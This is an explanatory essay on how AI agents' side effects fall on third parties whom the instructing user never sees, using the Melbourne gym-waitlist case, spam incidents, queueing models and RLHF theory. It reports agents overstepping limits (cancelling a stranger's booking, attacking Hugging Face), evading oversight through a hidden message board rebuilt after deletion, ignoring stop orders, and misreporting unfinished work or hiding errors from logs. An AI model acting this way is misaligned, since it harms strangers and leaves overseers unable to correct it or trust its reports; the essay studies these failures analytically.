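# Side effects of AI agents on third parties that the instructing user does not see

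## What the agent's user sees and what other people bear

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, calling a website or running code. A person states the goal and the agent works out the steps. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, mentions booking travel, reading email and scheduling appointments among the uses that have become mainstream, and notes that agents often work without supervision. Nearly all of these uses affect other people. When an agent books a seat, nobody else can have it, and every email it sends arrives in someone's inbox. The person who gave the instruction usually checks whether the seat was booked and the email was sent, but tends not to see the burden on other people.

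In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a small but unusually clear case of an AI agent's side effect on a stranger. Andrew Bird, of Melbourne (Tidy, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*), wanted a spot in a pilates class that often fills up. He gave the task to OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people assign tasks to an AI model through a chat app. His ran on Anthropic's model Claude. He was fourth on the waitlist for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's place while testing what it could do, and that he was now third. Bird told it to put the stranger back, but it could not. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the list, and nobody appears to have told them.

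Bird learned of the harm only because the agent told him. If he had skipped its message and checked only his place on the waitlist, he would have seen that he had moved from fourth to third. People often drop out of waitlists, so he could not have told from his new position that his own agent had removed a stranger.

The story rests on Bird's own account, which leaves room for doubt. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC report, dates the events to April and adds that Bird declined an interview and has deleted his original blog post without explaining why. He runs a company that sells AI document software, so a story about a very capable agent could help his business. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) made much the same point. The booking-software company would not discuss the case with ABC. The Australian Signals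 Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, issued advice on the case within a day, but took its facts from the ABC report.

The accounts also disagree about the order of events. According to The Next Web, ABC reported that the first cancellation happened before Bird asked for anything. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after his request, as a response to it. The order matters for assigning blame, since the security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had in effect invited the trick because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump to first place. It matters much less for what Bird could see. The case is useful as an example but is not evidence of how often such things happen.

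### The people and the terms

Bird was the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. He was also its operator, meaning the person or company that runs it, because he had set up the software himself. When a travel firm offers a booking agent to its customers, the firm is the operator and the customers are the principals. A third party is anyone other than the principal or operator who is affected by the agent's actions. In the Melbourne case, the third parties were the stranger, the other people on the list, the gym and the company behind its booking software.

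Other writers define "principal" differently. Anthropic counts itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users all as Claude's principals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) extends the term to an individual whom an AI system merely affects. Under that definition the stranger was also a principal, and the term no longer separates people who give instructions and judge results from people who can do neither. The narrower meaning is more useful here because that separation is most of the problem with harms of this sort.

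A side effect is a change the agent causes that isn't part of what the principal asked it to achieve. The stranger's removal from the queue was one. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) points out that Bird had never asked for it. But his request itself involved a loss for others. If the gym had offered a proper way to move him from fourth to first, three people would each have dropped one place, and he could have worked that out before asking. Losing a place in the queue altogether is a different loss, and it resulted from the agent's method. Axios describes the wider run of incidents similarly, with people setting the objective and agents improvising the means.

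An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the arrangement that produced it. The gym case contains both. The person in first position lost everything, while the people in second and third moved up alongside Bird without lifting a finger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that reads a vendor's web page and places an order on the strength of it. The order changes a rival's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, the risk that workers run, and none of these people took part in the decision to let the agent buy things. The paper builds expected harm out of four factors: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and the propagation, which is how far an error repeats before anyone stops it. The externality is that product summed over every party the action reaches. In symbols, with $j$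 running over the parties,

$$E=\sum_j p_j\,x_j\,a_j\,g_j .$$

The principal's own loss does not strictly belong in this sum, because externalities fall on outsiders. It is also the only loss the principal can be expected to feel.

The observation is the part of the outcome that the principal, or an automatic check, sees. For Bird it was a chat message that happened to include the bad news. The end-of-task check is the test, by a person or a program, that decides whether the agent did the task. A natural one here would be "is he higher on the list?" Feedback means the ratings, rewards or continued use through which the principal's judgement shapes the agent's later behaviour. If Bird had seen only the word "third" and sent a thumbs-up, the approval would have covered every step that led there, including the cancellation. A user's satisfaction is therefore little evidence of how the agent's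 actions affected anyone else.

### Why a harm goes unregistered

Often the principal cannot see the loss, because it shows up in a stranger's account on a server the principal has no access to, and the stranger doesn't know whom to complain to. In the gym case, the person who lost the place appears in the record only as a user ID. Even a principal with privileged access can miss what its agents do. Axios reports that during tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents used part of the company's own systems as a message board to swap credentials and ways of breaking in. OpenAI ran both the agents and the servers, but its researchers wiped the board while dealing with a server outage, without knowing it existed. Within two days, the agents had found another way to communicate.

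In other cases the principal finds out too late. Bird's message reached him when the cancellation could no longer be undone. In a much larger case, those OpenAI agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, Tuquero writes, and OpenAI took longer still to realise that its own agents were behind it. For a while, Hugging Face had no way of knowing whom to contact.

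Delay also multiplies the damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares the purchasing agent with a human clerk. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but the agent keeps placing orders influenced by the page until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In the paper's illustration, forty orders go out before anyone checks. The number of orders placed before a check is the factor $g_j$ above, and it grows with the time between checks.

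Better reporting to the user does not help when the user sees the harm in time to act and does not mind it. Bird seems to have minded about the stranger, since he asked for the cancellation to be reversed. But the agent had also found a way to book him into classes much further ahead than the gym allows, and each of those bookings takes a place before other members can try for it. The Next Web and the BBC both report the attempt to restore the stranger's place, but neither reports any attempt to give up the early bookings. Bird may have given them up without telling anyone. It would be ordinary if he had kept them, since he benefited and the harm was a slightly fuller timetable for people he will never meet.

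Official descriptions of the problem can miss cases where the user is happy with a result that harms someone else. ASD files the gym case under specification gaming, its term for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. That fits if Bird was dismayed. If he had been delighted, the result would not have conflicted with his intention and would not have counted as specification gaming, but the stranger would still have lost the place.

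The incentive behind not minding has a simple form in *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use people's online accounts on their behalf. Its authors write the cost that such use puts on platforms and third parties as

$$K(i_A)=\frac{\rho_0}{1+\rho_1 i_A},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the baseline risk, $i_A$ is investment on the agent's side and $\rho_1$ is how effectively that investment reduces the risk. When $\rho_1 i_A$ equals 1 the cost is half its baseline, at 3 it is a quarter, and it never reaches zero. The model then subtracts $K$ from the joint value that the user, the agent's side and the platform create when they cooperate, as though the three of them bore all of it. Part of it lands on outsiders. For that part, whoever pays for the precautions gets nothing back, unless liability or some other rule returns the loss to them.

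### When the loss is the principal's own

When an agent harms its own principal rather than a third party, the principal can notice the loss, because they look at their files, inbox and bank balance anyway, and they have every reason to complain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user will find the desktop empty and be furious. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions a real case in which a Meta executive noticed an AI assistant deleting their email inbox and repeatedly ordered it to stop, but it kept going.

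Users always have a reason to look for harm that an agent does to them, but they may not notice it. For example, *Model Spec* describes an assistant that puts a user's social security number into a web address on a dubious site, which the user could easily miss.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes an incident from early 2026 that affected both the user and other people. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Boyd was almost certain to notice because his own phone was filling up. If the agent had texted only the contacts, he would have depended on one of them to complain, and people mostly delete strange texts.

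Safeguards that rely on the principal have the same imbalance. *Model Spec* tells the assistant to prefer methods that disturb users "as well as non-users" as little as possible. But four of its eight examples of side effects concern the user's own money, files, data or time, and its model answer to a risky request is to check with the user by showing the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive old mail instead of deleting it. Checking with the user is sensible when the mail is theirs, but when the thing at risk belongs to a stranger, the agent is asking someone who will not be harmed by a wrong answer. The same weakness affects ASD's advice to keep a human reviewing and approving what agents do, especially where they deal with other users. Given how Bird reacted, that review would probably have saved the stranger's place, but it would have done less about the early bookings.

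### Four kinds of harm

*Delegation Rights* lists privacy leakage, fraud risk, system load and security vulnerabilities as harms that automated account use can cause. The harms can instead be grouped into four kinds by what the third party loses.

An agent's requests can use up capacity on a shared system, so the user gets an answer while other people get slower service or none. An agent can also take scarce resources, in which case the user sees a success that comes at someone else's expense. In Melbourne, for example, one person got a place on a list or in a class that another person lost.

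Unrequested messages take up their recipients' time and attention. Each one may be trivial, but an agent can send hundreds, as Boyd's did. The last kind of side effect is disclosure of data, where an agent doing a task passes on information about someone who never agreed to it. This may be the hardest of the four to catch, because that person still has everything they had before and, like the user, may never find out.

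## Why a satisfied user is no evidence that nobody else was harmed

Users can only rate what they see. Stating this limit precisely also shows when their approval is a warning sign and how often they would have to notice harm before their ratings protected anyone else.

### What a rating can contain

Let $H$ be the harm to third parties in a task, $O$ the observation and $F$ the feedback. Suppose the outcome of the task influences the feedback only through the observation. In the gym case, for instance, the cancelled place could affect Bird's opinion only through the chat message that mentioned it. A standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

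$$I(H;F)\le I(H;O).$$

$I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information of $X$ and $Y$, the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent. The proof takes two lines. The information that $O$ and $F$ jointly carry about $H$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(H;O)+I(H;F\mid O)=I(H;F)+I(H;O\mid F).$$

The second term on the left is zero because, once we know what the user saw, the rating adds no information about the stranger. The last term on the right can't be negative. So the rating contains at most as much information about the harm as what the user saw.

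Two outcomes that look the same to the user get the same feedback, apart from variation unrelated to the third party, such as the user's mood. Showing the same screen to a thousand raters averages out their moods, but it only measures precisely how much people like that screen. An AI judge that reads the same screen doesn't help either. *Future-as-Label* (2026) makes this point about training models to predict events. A judge model that re-evaluates what the predictor already had adds no new evidence, but seeing what actually happened does.

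More information can be lost when software has to infer from a user's words whether they were satisfied. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping agent that learned each night from the day's conversations with simulated users, some of whom gave up politely. In one conversation the agent bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly and left. In three of five runs, the agent mistook one to three such goodbyes for successes on the first night. Its exam scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. In the failed runs, at least 96% of what the agent learned from was failed attempts. The users in this study bore the losses themselves and knew the agent had not bought what they wanted. Harm to a third party is even harder to detect from the user's words, because the user has no dissatisfaction to hide.

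The inequality depends on its assumption, which can fail. A developer who reads the agent's logs can find the harm without relying on what the user sees. If the stranger complains to the user, the complaint becomes part of $O$. If the stranger uses an agent from the same operator, they may give that agent a bad rating for the lost place, even though it did nothing wrong. Training on that rating would discourage agents from waiting politely.

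### A polite route and a pushy route

In an invented example, an agent can book a class in two ways. The polite route succeeds 40% of the time and harms nobody. The pushy route succeeds 90% of the time but always does 3 units of harm to a stranger, where a successful booking is worth 1 unit. The user sees only whether the booking succeeded, and gives a rating of 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

| | Polite route | Pushy route |
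|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cost to a stranger | 0 | 3 |
| Total value | 0.4 | −2.1 |

The pushy route earns 0.5 more in ratings, although its total value is 2.5 lower.

Now suppose the agent takes the pushy route in 10 tasks out of 100. Nine of those succeed, along with 36 of the 90 polite attempts. Of the 45 satisfied users, 9 (20%) owe their booking to a stranger's loss. Of the 55 disappointed users, only one (just under 2%) had an agent that took the pushy route. The probability of harm is 10% before anyone looks at the result, and 20% once the user is known to be satisfied.

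In this example, the observation removes about 15% of the uncertainty about whether the agent pushed (0.072 of 0.469 bits). Mutual information doesn't show whether an observation makes harm more or less likely, but here a good result makes it more likely. Someone who knew that could treat success as a reason to check the logs. A training process that optimizes only for approval instead reinforces the behavior that led to the success.

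If both routes succeed equally often, a success doesn't change the probability of harm. If each works 40% of the time, 4 of the 40 successes are pushy, and the probability stays at 10%. Approval can also be evidence against harm. If the gym's software usually locks out accounts that try tricks, so that the pushy route works only 20% of the time, then 2 of 38 successes are pushy. The probability that a satisfied user's request harmed someone then falls from 10% to about 5%.

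A user's satisfaction is no evidence either way only if harmful and harmless routes produce pleasing results equally often. Otherwise, it is evidence for or against harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) distinguishes side effects that stop an agent from completing its task from those that don't. Success is reassuring only about the first kind, which is also relatively easy to identify. The survey's example of the second kind is a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles. The passenger arrives sooner and pedestrians get wet, so a punctual arrival is, if anything, mild evidence that someone was splashed.

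Something similar may happen with advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared how people responded to flattering and non-flattering AI models when discussing a conflict with another person. People who got flattering answers rated them higher and were more likely to say they would return. They were also 28% less willing to repair the conflict in a study with hypothetical chats, and 10% less willing in one with live chats. Both studies measured intentions rather than what happened to the other person, so they show higher ratings alongside a greater risk to someone else, but not actual harm.

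### What training does with each case

Suppose an operator trains the booking agent by copying its successes. In each round, the agent uses each route as often as that route appeared among the previous round's successful bookings. With success rates of 90% and 40%, every round multiplies the odds of the pushy route by 2.25. Its share rises from 10% to 20%, 36%, 56% and then 74%. Over those four rounds, the share of satisfied users rises from 45% to 77%, and the average harm to strangers from 0.3 to 2.2 units per task. To the operator, the product seems to be getting better. Real training methods are more elaborate, but any method that raises average approval also favors the pushy route.

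If the two routes succeed equally often, this kind of training leaves the share of pushy bookings at 10% but does nothing to stop it from rising. If the pushy route is also slightly faster and users like speed, they will tend to approve of it more, and training will start to increase its share.

When the agent's tricks usually fail, training reduces harm, and the share of pushy behavior roughly halves in each round. But strangers' safety then depends on the gym's safeguards and the agent's lack of skill. If a better model gets past the safeguards 90% of the time, training on the same ratings from the same users starts to increase harm. An operator that had seen harm fall for a year would find no warning of this change in its ratings.

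### How much harm users would have to notice

Now let the user find out about some of the harm. With probability $q$ the user notices that the pushy route hurt somebody, and then takes $c$ points off the rating. The pushy route's average rating becomes $0.9-qc$, while the polite route stays at 0.4. The polite route comes out ahead only if

$$qc>0.5.$$

If the user deducts the stranger's full loss ($c=3$), the user must notice more than one in six cases ($q > 1/6$). If the user deducts 1 point, which only cancels the credit for the booking, the user must notice more than half. If the user doesn't much mind the harm and deducts less than half a point, the pushy route still scores higher even if the user notices every case.

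Noticing one case in six is a modest requirement when the harm turns up in the user's own inbox, but a demanding one when it occurs in an account the user can't open. The one-in-six threshold also depends on these success rates. If the pushy route always worked and the polite route never did, $qc$ would have to exceed 1, so with $c=3$ the user would have to notice more than a third of cases. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general condition of this kind for a monitor that reads the agent's whole record. They show that honest behaviour is the better strategy for the agent if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors.

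Penalties for noticed harm also give the agent a reason to hide harm. If $q$ is one half and $c$ is 3, the pushy route averages −0.6, well below the polite route. A quiet version of the pushy route might leave the stranger out of the agent's summary and succeed 85% of the time, because covering up takes some effort. If the user never notices the harm, the quiet version averages 0.85, which is higher than either of the other routes.

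Agents sometimes leave bad news out of their reports. In one test from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent had to revoke login credentials, but its tools failed and it couldn't reach the system. It recognised that it didn't know whether the credentials still worked, but reported the job as complete. The test included an incentive to deceive, so it shows that agents can do this, but not how often they do it without such an incentive. In the booking example, $O$ often consists only of the agent's summary.

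### What human feedback can and cannot settle

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the limit on how much a cleverer learner could get out of the same ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this widely used method, people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns to produce what they prefer.

In their model, a return function $G$ gives the true worth of every complete course of events $s$, by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator sees only an observation $o$ and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about what really happened. The worth of $o$ in the evaluator's eyes is then an average over those beliefs:

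$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

The evaluator usually prefers whichever of two observations has the higher average, and errs more often when the averages are close. The probability of preferring $o$ to $o'$ is $\sigma\big(\beta[(BG)(o)-(BG)(o')]\big)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ measures how consistent the evaluator is.

Now give the learner every advantage: unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of how the evaluator forms beliefs and makes choices. The theorem says that another return function $\tilde G$ fits all the feedback exactly when

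$$\tilde G=G+G'+k,\qquad G'\in\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma .$$

The constant $k$ is harmless, since adding the same amount to every outcome changes no decision. The ambiguity that matters comes from the other term, $G'$. Because $G'$ is in $\ker B$, it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. Because it is also in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, it can arise from adding up rewards for the individual states the world passes through. If zero is the only function that meets both conditions, the feedback determines the evaluator's true return function up to a constant. Otherwise, no learner can identify that function without a further assumption. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* is one of several works on this situation, in which several reward functions are equally plausible given the same feedback.

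In the booking example, two users can give identical ratings forever even though one wants the agent never to push and the other is best served by an agent that always does. The first user counts a stranger's loss as fully as their own, so a polite booking is worth 1 and a pushy booking, which costs the stranger 3, is worth 1 − 3 = −2. On seeing "booked", this user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent pushed, so the message is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. The second user has the same beliefs and values failed attempts the same way, but values a polite booking at 0 and a pushy one at 2. For this user the message is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2, which is also 0.4.

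Most of the theorem's assumptions make learning easier than it would be in practice. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the model. They also leave out the case where the AI tells the human how things went, which is normal for an agent that writes its own summary. The finding that feedback can be insufficient is therefore fairly robust, while the finding that it is sometimes enough depends more on the assumptions. However, the paper also proves that where no ambiguity exists, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

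$G$ contains the evaluator's own values. If the evaluator gives strangers no weight, $G$ leaves out their losses, and a learner that recovered $G$ perfectly would still ignore those losses.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't model the evaluator's beliefs and treats what the evaluator observes as the whole outcome. Lang and colleagues prove that if this produces a policy worse than the true best one, and observations follow deterministically from events, the policy must do at least one of two things. It may score better by making the evaluator overestimate the result more than the best policy would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating the result, which they call overjustification.

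In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, the agent gets the best rating by hiding errors. In another, the agent fills the log with detail that the evaluator would rather not read, because the evaluator would take silence for idleness. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took account of the evaluator's limited view found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

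*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers trained on the correct reward instead, evaluators' approval and how often they accepted wrong answers both rose much less.

Later theoretical work is slightly more hopeful. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models an evaluator's beliefs about a few features, such as "booked" and "stranger displaced", instead of beliefs about whole courses of events. The ambiguity disappears if those beliefs, taken across all observations, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. An evaluator who never suspects displacement does not meet this condition, because their belief about that feature never varies.

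But the evaluator doesn't have to see the harm every time. Suppose users notice only one pushy booking in twenty. Ordinary feedback would then favor pushy bookings, because it needs users to notice one in six. A learner that knew in which bookings the users understood what had happened could look at those alone, work out that displacing someone lowers the score by 3 points, and subtract that amount for every pushy booking in its logs. It would need a reliable account of what each user believed. Lang and Forré suggest building one out of existing AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea.

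### Ratings given in hindsight

Much harm comes to light late, so a natural remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping chatbots. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television has to ask the chatbot which ones have that resolution. A chatbot that learns from ratings given at the end of the chat benefits from claiming that a television has it. The researchers instead simulated the purchase and its result, showed both to the evaluator (itself a language model), and only then asked for a judgement.

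Each of 200 people then shopped with one of the two chatbots. Satisfaction ranges from 1 to 5. Utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
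| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate satisfaction ratings, though one chatbot left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Among that chatbot's users, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the immediate rating and utility.

This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters for harm to users. It doesn't carry over to third parties, because the shoppers learned in hindsight only whether their own purchase suited them. In the inequality, hindsight adds only facts about the user to $O$. A person who has attended the pilates class knows whether it was any good but still knows nothing about who missed it. A simulation could in principle also include the effects on strangers, but its usefulness would then depend on how accurately the simulating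 model represented who they were and what they stood to lose.

Delayed ratings of real events can also miss harm to third parties. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again after a related email arrived. Over two weeks, eight participants gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. The sample was small, and trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change, so this is at most a hint that early ratings are too high. The second rating was triggered by an email in the user's own Gmail account, and such emails seldom report a stranger's loss.

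One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues. She lowered her rating after one of them told her that the policy had been repealed. The colleague's knowledge affected the rating because the colleague knew her, knew the facts and knew where the mistake had come from. The person whom Bird's agent removed from the waitlist presumably had none of those advantages.

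A judge that sees everything an agent did can still miss harm to other people if it is asked about something else. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had AI judges score 2,849 agent actions, showing them progressively more of what happened after each action. In a household task, seeing everything helped a judge recognise which earlier steps had made it possible to heat a mug. But the judges were always asked how much an action had advanced the task, so a judge could see the agent cancel a stranger's place and correctly score it as progress.

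### Why effort moves to what is measured

Economists studied this problem in the design of pay long before AI agents existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker whose employer can measure only some of the worker's duties. Paying by the piece increases output, but workers may let quality fall or, if the employer checks quality, neglect the machines they share. Likewise, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching what the test doesn't cover.

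The mechanism is competition for attention. Suppose the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so that an hour on one duty is as tiring as an hour on another. The worker then moves hours to wherever they earn most. If one duty pays something and the other pays nothing because nobody can measure it, the unmeasured duty gets no time at all. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured duty is

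$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured duty is worth to the employer. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one duty raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how fast the cost of the unmeasured duty rises with effort on it. When the duties compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the employer should pay less for measured results than they are worth. If $B_2$ is large enough, the best rate is zero or even negative. When the duties support each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay more.

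In one of their propositions, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This works because, in the model, people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as they are asked. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who can't measure an important duty can forbid the activities that compete with it instead of relying on incentives. For the booking agent, a weaker reward for success would correspond to the fixed sum, and a ban on touching other members' bookings would correspond to the employer's rule.

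The comparison is loose, because an agent has no wages and doesn't get tired. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the comparison more exact by treating a trained model as if it divided a limited amount of effort among many aspects of quality. An aspect that the principal values at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards at $r_i$ gets the weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $\lambda$ is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. An aspect outside the evaluation gets only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, so it receives less effort than it should, or at best the right amount.

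They also argue that tools make this worse. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a share $\alpha$ of pairs interact, $T$ tools create at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$ aspects to check. If a tenth of pairs interact and evaluators manage one check per tool, they cover at most 69% of the aspects with 10 tools and 17% with 100. They assume this growth in interacting pairs rather than measuring it, and a single well-chosen check might cover many pairs at once. But coverage plausibly does fall as agents combine more tools, such as email, calendars and payments.

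In both models, the principal values the neglected duty. The employer owns the shared machines and will eventually have to repair them, so it has a reason to lower the piece rate. When the neglected duty is care for strangers, its value to the principal may be close to zero. If it is zero, $B_2$ drops out of the equation for pay, and full-strength rewards for success look right. Wang and Huang's weight $w_i$ for that duty is also zero, however well the AI model has absorbed its principal's goals.

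### Principals who care about strangers

Many people do care when an agent harms someone else. Bird, for example, asked his agent to put the stranger back. But that concern won't necessarily affect users' ratings or, through them, how agents behave.

Even a decent user can't tell apart outcomes that look the same, though. The user who counts a stranger's loss in full and suspects a 20% chance of pushing behind every success can mark all bookings down from 1 to 0.4, and all failures down slightly, to about −0.05. That penalises polite bookings as much as pushy ones. The pushy route still produces more bookings, so it still comes out ahead, by about 0.23 instead of 0.5. The ratings would be right if the user knew exactly how often the agent pushed and reasoned perfectly from there, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, and a user with that knowledge would hardly need to look at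 the result.

A principal who cares about outsiders may ask to see the logs, which raises $q$, although others may prefer not to know. An agent may also have learned to consider outsiders from something other than ratings. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that developers need such sources because a request may involve another person's data or public safety, and the current user's preferences are an incomplete guide to those.

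The most direct remedy is for a user who cares about other people to tell the agent not to touch their bookings. If the agent usually obeys, this helps at once. Suppose the instruction cuts the share of pushy bookings from 10% to 1%. Strangers then lose a tenth of what they lost before, without any change in users' ratings. But the user still can't see which bookings broke the rule, and still approves of them. If the operator keeps training the agent to copy its successes, the odds of a pushy booking grow by the same factor of 2.25 each round, and after three rounds the share is back at 10%.

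## Load on shared systems and the taking of scarce resources

An online service has a limited number of machines and people to maintain them, and all its users share both. An agent can take up a large part of either while doing something as harmless as looking up a date.

### How one task becomes thousands of requests

A person checking when a council meets will open a page or two and probably give up if the site is down, whereas an agent usually retries a failed request. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the agent needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, which is 2 when half of them fail and 10 when nine in ten do. Requests tend to fail when a service is overloaded, so agents send the most requests when the service is least able to answer them.

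Retries also multiply when each layer of software makes its own. An agent may call a tool three times before giving up, the tool may call its networking software three times per attempt, and that software may contact the site three times per call. A site that is down then receives 27 requests for one page.

Operators can also run several copies of an agent on the same task and keep the best answer. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of finding an answer worth 10 dollars to the user. The $n$th copy matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds an expected $10\times0.3\times0.7^{\,n-1}$ dollars. If each copy costs the user 10 cents, the user gains most by running ten. If each copy also costs the service and its other users 50 cents, the best number for everyone combined is five. The extra five copies gain the user about 90 cents after the user's own costs, but cost other people 2.50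 dollars. The user sees only that the success rate is 97% instead of 83%.

Waiting for something to change also takes an agent little effort. If it checks a booking page every ten seconds for a cancellation, it sends 8,640 requests a day, while a person would get bored after five or six checks.

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers found that agents had requested a single campus news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff spotted the traffic in the university's public visitor statistics and linked it to a group of agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Nolan's request for comment. The agents were working on FBI crime statistics, a task unrelated to the university.

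Nolan doesn't mention any slowdown at Vanderbilt, and there may not have been one. Whether requests slow a service down depends much less on their total number than on how fast they arrive and how busy the service already is. Thirty thousand requests spread over a month come to one every 86 seconds, which any web server can handle. If they all arrived within five minutes, they would take up the whole capacity of a service that can answer 100 a second.

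### Why a busy service slows down so suddenly

The simplest model of a queue shows how much this matters. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and one server can handle an average of $\mu$ per second, in order. The time each request needs is also random, and the time already spent on it doesn't help predict the time left.

A new request finds $L$ others in the system on average. Each of them takes $1/\mu$ seconds, and so does the new request itself, which gives a mean delay of $W=(L+1)/\mu$. But $L$ must equal $\lambda W$, because $\lambda$ requests arrive every second and each stays for $W$ seconds. Putting the two together gives

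$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

The delay depends on the spare capacity, which can disappear quickly. A service that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80 has a mean delay of 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. If agents add 15 requests a second, traffic grows by less than a fifth, but the spare capacity falls from 20 to 5 and the mean delay quadruples to 200 milliseconds for everyone.

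The agents' tasks still finish. An agent that makes 50 requests one after another now waits 10 seconds in total instead of 2.5, and its user won't notice if the whole task takes several minutes. But each of the other 80 requests per second also takes 150 milliseconds longer, which adds up to 12 seconds of extra waiting for every second that passes. The agents' own requests add only 3 seconds, so other people bear four fifths of the increase.

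Each further request delays the ones behind it. Differentiating the total time spent waiting, $\lambda W$, gives the full cost of an extra request, and subtracting the request's own delay leaves the part that falls on others:

$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}-\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}=\frac{\lambda}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}.$$

| Requests arriving per second | Mean delay | Extra waiting that one more request causes for others, in total |
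|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 milliseconds | 6 milliseconds |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds | 3.8 seconds |

The same request does about 600 times as much harm at the busiest of these levels as at the quietest. An agent can time the replies it gets, but it can easily overlook a 200-millisecond delay when its AI model spends seconds working out the next step, and the user sees even less than the agent does.

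When requests arrive faster than the server's limit of 100 a second, the queue keeps growing. At 105 a second, it grows by five every second, so after ten minutes 3,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes half a minute. By then, many users' software has timed out and sent the request again. If every ordinary request is sent twice and the server still processes the abandoned ones, the original 80 requests a second become 160, which can keep the service overloaded even after the agents stop sending requests.

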